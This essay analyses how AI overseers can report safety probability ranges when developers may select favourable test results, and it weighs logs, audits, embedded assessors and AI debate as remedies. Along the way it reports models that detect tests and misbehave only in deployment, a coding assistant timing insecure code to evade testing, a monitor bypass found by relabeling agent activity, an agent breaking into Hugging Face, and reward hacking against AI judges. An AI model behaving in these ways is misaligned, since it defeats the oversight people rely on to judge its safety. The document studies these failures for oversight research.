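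The overseer can discourage readers from simply taking the midpoint of a range by stating the condition behind each end, as in "0.99 if the developer reported every test, 0.5 if it kept testing until it had ten passes". Neither condition leads to the midpoint, 0.745, so a reader who wants a single number has to think about which condition is more likely. Some readers will still ignore the conditions.

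### Intervals around forensic evidence

Forensic scientists have argued for years about a similar choice. An expert who compares glass from a suspect's clothes with glass from a broken window may report a likelihood ratio for the claim that the glass on the clothes came from that window. If glass from the window is certain to match, and the expert thinks that either 0.5 percent or 5 percent of other glass would also match, the ratio is either 200 or 20.

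The forensic statistician Franco Taroni and colleagues oppose putting an interval around the ratio. They think uncertainty about how common the glass is belongs inside the calculation. An expert who thinks the two figures equally likely should average them to get 2.75 percent and report a ratio of about 36. Because this ratio already includes the uncertainty, an interval would count it twice and leave the court unsure which number to use.

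Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST, reply that the average depends on the expert's choices. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016), they argue that no single number is an objective or authoritative measure of what the evidence is worth. They reanalyse a published case involving glass and show that different assumptions can lead to different conclusions even when they all fit the available data. They propose a "lattice of assumptions", which arranges the possible assumptions so that a reader can see how the answer changes from one set to another. Slides presenting their case on the US Department of Justice website list choices that affect the ratio, including the relevant population, the statistical model and sampling bias. A ratio may be right for the expert who calculated it, but jurors have no reason to adopt that expert's choices, especially if another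 expert arrives at a very different number.

Critics responded that this attacks a practice nobody defends. *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018) concludes that experts should give the court the likelihood ratio and explain how they constructed it and what they based it on. So both sides want the court to see the assumptions, but they disagree about whether the expert should choose among them or show what follows from each.

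In the testing example, Taroni's approach gives a likelihood ratio of 6.1 for a developer trusted 90 percent, using Noor and Yang's mixture of trust and suspicion. Lund and Iyer's approach gives a list of figures from 1 to 99, each with its selection rule. The forensic precedent shows that an experienced profession can disagree for a long time about which format to use, and that either is usable if the expert explains the assumptions.

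But averaging is easier to defend for glass than for AI evaluations. Laboratories can survey windows and clothing to estimate how common a type of glass is, and a larger survey gives a better estimate. Nobody has a comparable survey of how often AI developers discard failures. A window manufacturer has no interest in making its glass seem rare, but an AI developer benefits if the overseer underestimates how many tests it ran. In court, the defence can call its own expert to challenge the prosecution's assumptions, but an AI company's evaluation may have no opposing expert with access to the same files.

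### Probability and confidence in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts also work with sources that may be trying to deceive them. US agencies ask them to judge separately how likely something is and how much confidence they have in that assessment, given the quality of their sources and reasoning. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' standards for analysis, tells analysts not to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. Someone who remembers only that the CIA thought a research-related origin more likely will think its view was much firmer than it was.

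Climate scientists make the same distinction when they report climate sensitivity. METR's reviewers came close to making it when they agreed that Anthropic's risk was low but doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. An overseer could likewise report that the system is probably safe, but that confidence is low because nobody outside the company knows how many tests it ran.

This is easier to read than a credal set, and it separates the likely answer from the quality of the evidence. However, a reader told only "low confidence" does not know how far the probability might move, or in which direction. With ten passes and a prior of 0.5, a search for passes can at worst return the probability to 0.5. In the publishing example, where developers of unsafe systems may be the ones who publish, it could fall to 0.1. An overseer might attach "low confidence" to both, but a regulator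 who needs only better-than-even odds could act in the first case and not in the second.

Confidence levels also combine problems that have different remedies. An overseer might lack confidence because there were only three tests, because two experts disagreed, or because the developer chose which results to show. More tests would help with the first problem but might not help with the third. Intelligence agencies can sometimes check a doubtful informant against an intercepted message or a satellite photograph that the informant could not have influenced. Before a model's release, all of an overseer's evidence may come through the developer, so low confidence is more likely to stay low until the developer gives someone else access.

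## What would make the range narrower

If an overseer's range is wide because all the evidence came through the developer, the overseer can look for evidence the developer did not choose.

### Tests the overseer chooses

The overseer could draw five new tests at random from a pool the developer has never seen, run them and keep every result. Each pass would multiply the odds that the system is safe by 1.58, so five passes would multiply them by about 10. The range of 0.50 to 0.99 would become 0.91 to 0.999. The lower end assumes that the developer's ten passes provide no evidence of safety, so its increase comes entirely from the overseer's tests.

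With the payoffs used earlier, a regulator who decides by the worst case needs the lower end of the range to reach 0.8 for a restricted release and about 0.973 for a full one. Four passes are enough for a restricted release and eight for a full one.

The overseer may not get this result, because a safe system fails at least one of five tests 23 percent of the time. Four passes and one failure would give a range of 0.44 to 0.99. An overseer who then drew five more tests and ignored the first five would be selecting evidence too.

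How much passes narrow the range also depends on the starting range. In the publishing example, five passes move it from 0.1–0.9 to 0.53–0.99. But if the overseer cannot rule out that the developer publishes its list only when the system is unsafe, the lower end is 0, and no number of passes will raise it.

Choosing the new tests at random prevents the developer from selecting the evidence, but a system that recognises a test can still affect the result by changing its behaviour. If an overseer can't rule out an unsafe system that recognises every test and passes as often as a safe one, the range after the new tests is 0.50 to 0.999, which is no narrower than before.

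In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examine this problem using the example of a coding assistant that has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. The developer runs 1,000 tests and, if the assistant never writes insecure code, uses it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random 1 percent of the time, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

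In another case, the assistant can't tell tests from real use, but it chooses how often to misbehave to do the most damage without getting caught. Its best rate is about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37 percent chance of a clean record. If it gets through, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is therefore only 1/0.37, or 2.7, and the posterior probability that the assistant is aligned is 0.73. Running 10,000 tests instead would leave the posterior at 0.73, because the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often, but it would cut the expected damage to about one piece.

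Realistic tests can therefore limit harm even when they do little to narrow the range. They can still fail if real use contains signs that no tester can imitate. Kovařík and colleagues show that a system may then do best by behaving perfectly until it sees such a sign, so more tests would never catch it.

### Logs, registration and caps

Developers will still run most tests themselves, so overseers also need rules that limit what developers can leave out. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to commit in advance to what they will report. It also asks whether they kept full logs, including failures and retries, detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct each run. If the ten passes came with such a log, the overseer could rule out hidden failures and report 0.99, setting aside any doubt about test recognition.

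*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes logs that record which version of the code produced them. The published release lists a hash of each log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use these records to check that the researchers fixed the rules before they had the results. But readers can't tell from the hash of one log whether there was another, so somebody outside the company would have to count the runs, perhaps from computing records.

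Registering tests in advance works best if the model does not exist yet, because the developer can't have already tried them in private. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 models, registered their protocol on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. An AI developer has its own model long before release, so a regulator would want the tests registered before training begins.

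Plans often need to change, so a registration is of little use unless researchers record the changes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logs 147 amendments to its study and retains every negative result, so a reader can judge whether the amendments favoured a particular conclusion.

A cap limits how long a developer can search for good results. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommended a strict limit on how many private variants a company may test before each launch, along with disclosure of how many it tried. The site is now called Arena, and its policy of April 30, 2026 set no fixed limit. Companies may still test several unreleased variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant. But they cannot stop a test of a public model once it begins, and a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after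 release. These later votes help because the company did not use them to choose the variant.

The effect of a cap also depends on what counts as one attempt. For example, the developer might have to run a registered set of ten tests as a whole, but be allowed to repeat the set and publish only its best result.

| Complete attempts at the ten tests | Posterior after a perfect result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
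| 4 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 27 | 0.87 |

Even 27 hidden attempts at a whole set lower the posterior less than five hidden single tests, which reduced it to 0.71. This is because a developer that can drop individual failures needs only ten passes in total, while one that must report whole sets needs ten in a row. Requiring complete sets may therefore help an overseer more than a low cap on single tests.

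| Measure | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests drawn by the overseer | The developer's choice of tests and results | A system that recognises tests |
| Complete log | Failures missing from that log | Other logs, and a choice of easy tests |
| Registration in advance | Tests and pass marks chosen after the results | Unreported runs of the registered tests |
| Cap on unreported runs | Searches longer than the cap | Any search within it |

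### Auditors and assessors inside the company

Someone has to check that the developer followed these rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors do this with access to non-public information. Depending on the audit, that could include a model's internals, training processes, records of computing use and interviews with staff.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline. The second requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible at present, so an overseer who wants to rule out a forged log still has to assume something about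 the developer's honesty.

They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A company that could hire five auditors and publish only the most favourable report would be selecting audits, just as the reporter in the testing example selected passing results.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, go further, proposing to place evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees who do similar work. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Changing one setting relabeled an agent's activity so that the monitor ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to find without knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

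Assessors inside a company may also be less affected by models recognizing tests, because they can examine a model during training and in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2 percent of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20 percent later. Some signs of scheming can appear during training and then disappear from view, so a test of the finished model would miss them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

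Access has often been partial. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating that break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

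Even long access to a company may leave a wide range. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic involved about fifteen interviews and more than eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on one index of capabilities were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis. This second range is similar to the one an overseer would report across different selection rules, because each figure depends on particular assumptions.

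The public may also see less than the assessors did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows evaluators some information it considers too sensitive to publish and has them share their conclusions. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the public version of Anthropic's August report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident that the figure was below 2.

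Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. METR did something similar in November by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

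Some concessions that might persuade companies to take part would reintroduce selection. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A published assessment would then be like the list of ten passes, because readers would not know how many unfavourable assessments had never appeared. An overseer could rule out hidden withdrawals only if the contract required the evaluators to announce every assessment at the start.

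### Opposing AI advisers

An overseer who relies on a single AI adviser has the same selection problem. Researchers study this arrangement as *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

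In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers, so each has a reason to mention what the other left out. If one adviser quotes ten passes, an opponent with the full log can point out the failures. But debate can't recover the missing results if both advisers have seen only the ten passes.

Early experiments gave judges questions about a story they could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that human debaters helped more than human consultants, but AI debaters did not, partly because they quoted much less useful evidence from the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI advisers with human judges on claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological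 topics.

| Experiment | Correct with debate | Correct with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human advisers | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden story, AI advisers | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs | 71.1%, up from 64.2% | 55.9%, down from 63.4% |
| Unfamiliar topics | 57.6%, up from 41.3% | 48.8%, down from 51.3% |

We can roughly convert these accuracies into likelihood ratios if we assume that a judge is equally likely to be wrong in either direction and does not base the verdict on the same ten passes. If the judge is right 84 percent of the time, a verdict of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.16, or about 5, and moves the range from 0.50–0.99 to 0.84–0.998. At 57.6 percent accuracy, the ratio is 1.4, which is lower than the ratio for one passed test of the overseer's own choosing.

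Debate may be more useful when judges say how sure they are. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data, judgments made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident. Persuasive style can mislead people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that techniques such as jargon and longer arguments moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

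Results are more mixed when a weaker AI model is the judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

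Developers can also use debate to train models. A model trained to please a weaker AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer during training on mathematics problems. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained the model against the correct answers. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it learned to win by writing at length.

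### When every debater gives the wrong answer

Competition between advisers does not guarantee honest answers. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a naive judge, who takes each piece of evidence at face value. Several debaters who know which of two answers is true announce their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they disagree, they all present evidence for their own answers and the judge picks one. If they agree, the judge must accept their answer without a debate.

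Each debater mainly wants to be chosen, and all those who gave the winning answer are equally likely to be. The debaters also have a very slight preference about whether the judge gets the right answer. Evidence for the true answer is slightly more or slightly less persuasive than evidence for the false one.

Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for, but the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Sornwanee proves that with an even number of debaters, all of them give the true answer, and with an odd number, all of them give the false one. The cases of two and three debaters show why:

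- With two, disagreement produces a tie in the amount of evidence, and the truth wins because it is slightly more persuasive. Nobody gains by defending the false answer, so both tell the truth.
- With three, the answer with two supporters wins. If the first two disagree, the third can make either side win and would share the victory with one other debater in both cases, so the slight preference for misleading the judge decides it. The first two can foresee this, and all three give the false answer.

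If the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, the results are reversed. The debaters tell the truth when their number is odd and give the false answer when it is even. Their answer depends on how easy the truth is to defend when the number is even, and on what they want the judge to believe when it is odd. An overseer who knows neither can't choose a safe number. Agreement among the debaters would not help either, because they agree in all of these cases.

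The model is very simple, and its judge is more naive than an overseer needs to be. It still shows that an overseer can't exclude a selection rule just because several advisers compete. The overseer also needs evidence about what the advisers want and whether the judge can check what they say.

### What a usable report would contain

To help a regulator act, an oversight report should give the probability range, the selection rules considered possible, the main reason the range is wide, and the evidence that would narrow it. The last two require some calculation, because the most obvious gap in the evidence may not be the one that widens the range most.

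Suppose the overseer has the developer's ten passes and five from their own tests. They don't know whether the developer searched for its passes. They also don't know what share of tests an unsafe system would recognise, only that it is at most 96 percent. The range is then 0.52 to 0.999. The table shows how the range would change if the overseer settled one of these questions.

| Question settled | Range after a reassuring answer | Range after a worrying answer |
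|---|---|---|
| Did the developer report every test? | 0.56 to 0.999 (yes) | 0.52 to 0.91 (no, it searched without limit) |
| How many tests would an unsafe system recognise? | 0.91 to 0.999 (none) | 0.52 to 0.56 (96 percent) |

Finding out how often an unsafe system recognises tests would narrow the range a great deal, whatever the answer, while a complete log would leave it wide whatever the log showed. The overseer should therefore spend the next month on how often such systems recognise tests, perhaps by repeating the tests in realistic settings as a TRACE audit does, before asking for more of the developer's records.

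The report could put this in a few lines:

> The probability that this system is safe is between 0.52 and 0.999, from a prior of 0.5. We get the lower figure by assuming that the developer searched for its ten passes and that an unsafe system would recognise 96 percent of tests. We get the upper figure by assuming that the developer reported every test and that an unsafe system would recognise none. We excluded forged results and developers that publish only when a system is unsafe. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about how many of our tests an unsafe system would recognise. If it would recognise none, the range would be 0.91 to 0.999.

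A regulator who wants the lower end of the range to be at least 0.8 can see from this that the system does not qualify yet, and what evidence might change that. The developer can see it too, so the overseer should choose the next tests and, before running them, commit to publishing the results.

If the overseer relied on confidential evidence, the report should also state whether either end of the range depends on it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits. Brundage and colleagues would also state the conditions under which a finding stays valid, and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For this system, one condition could be that the developer has not retrained the model,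 since a new version might recognise tests that the old one did not.
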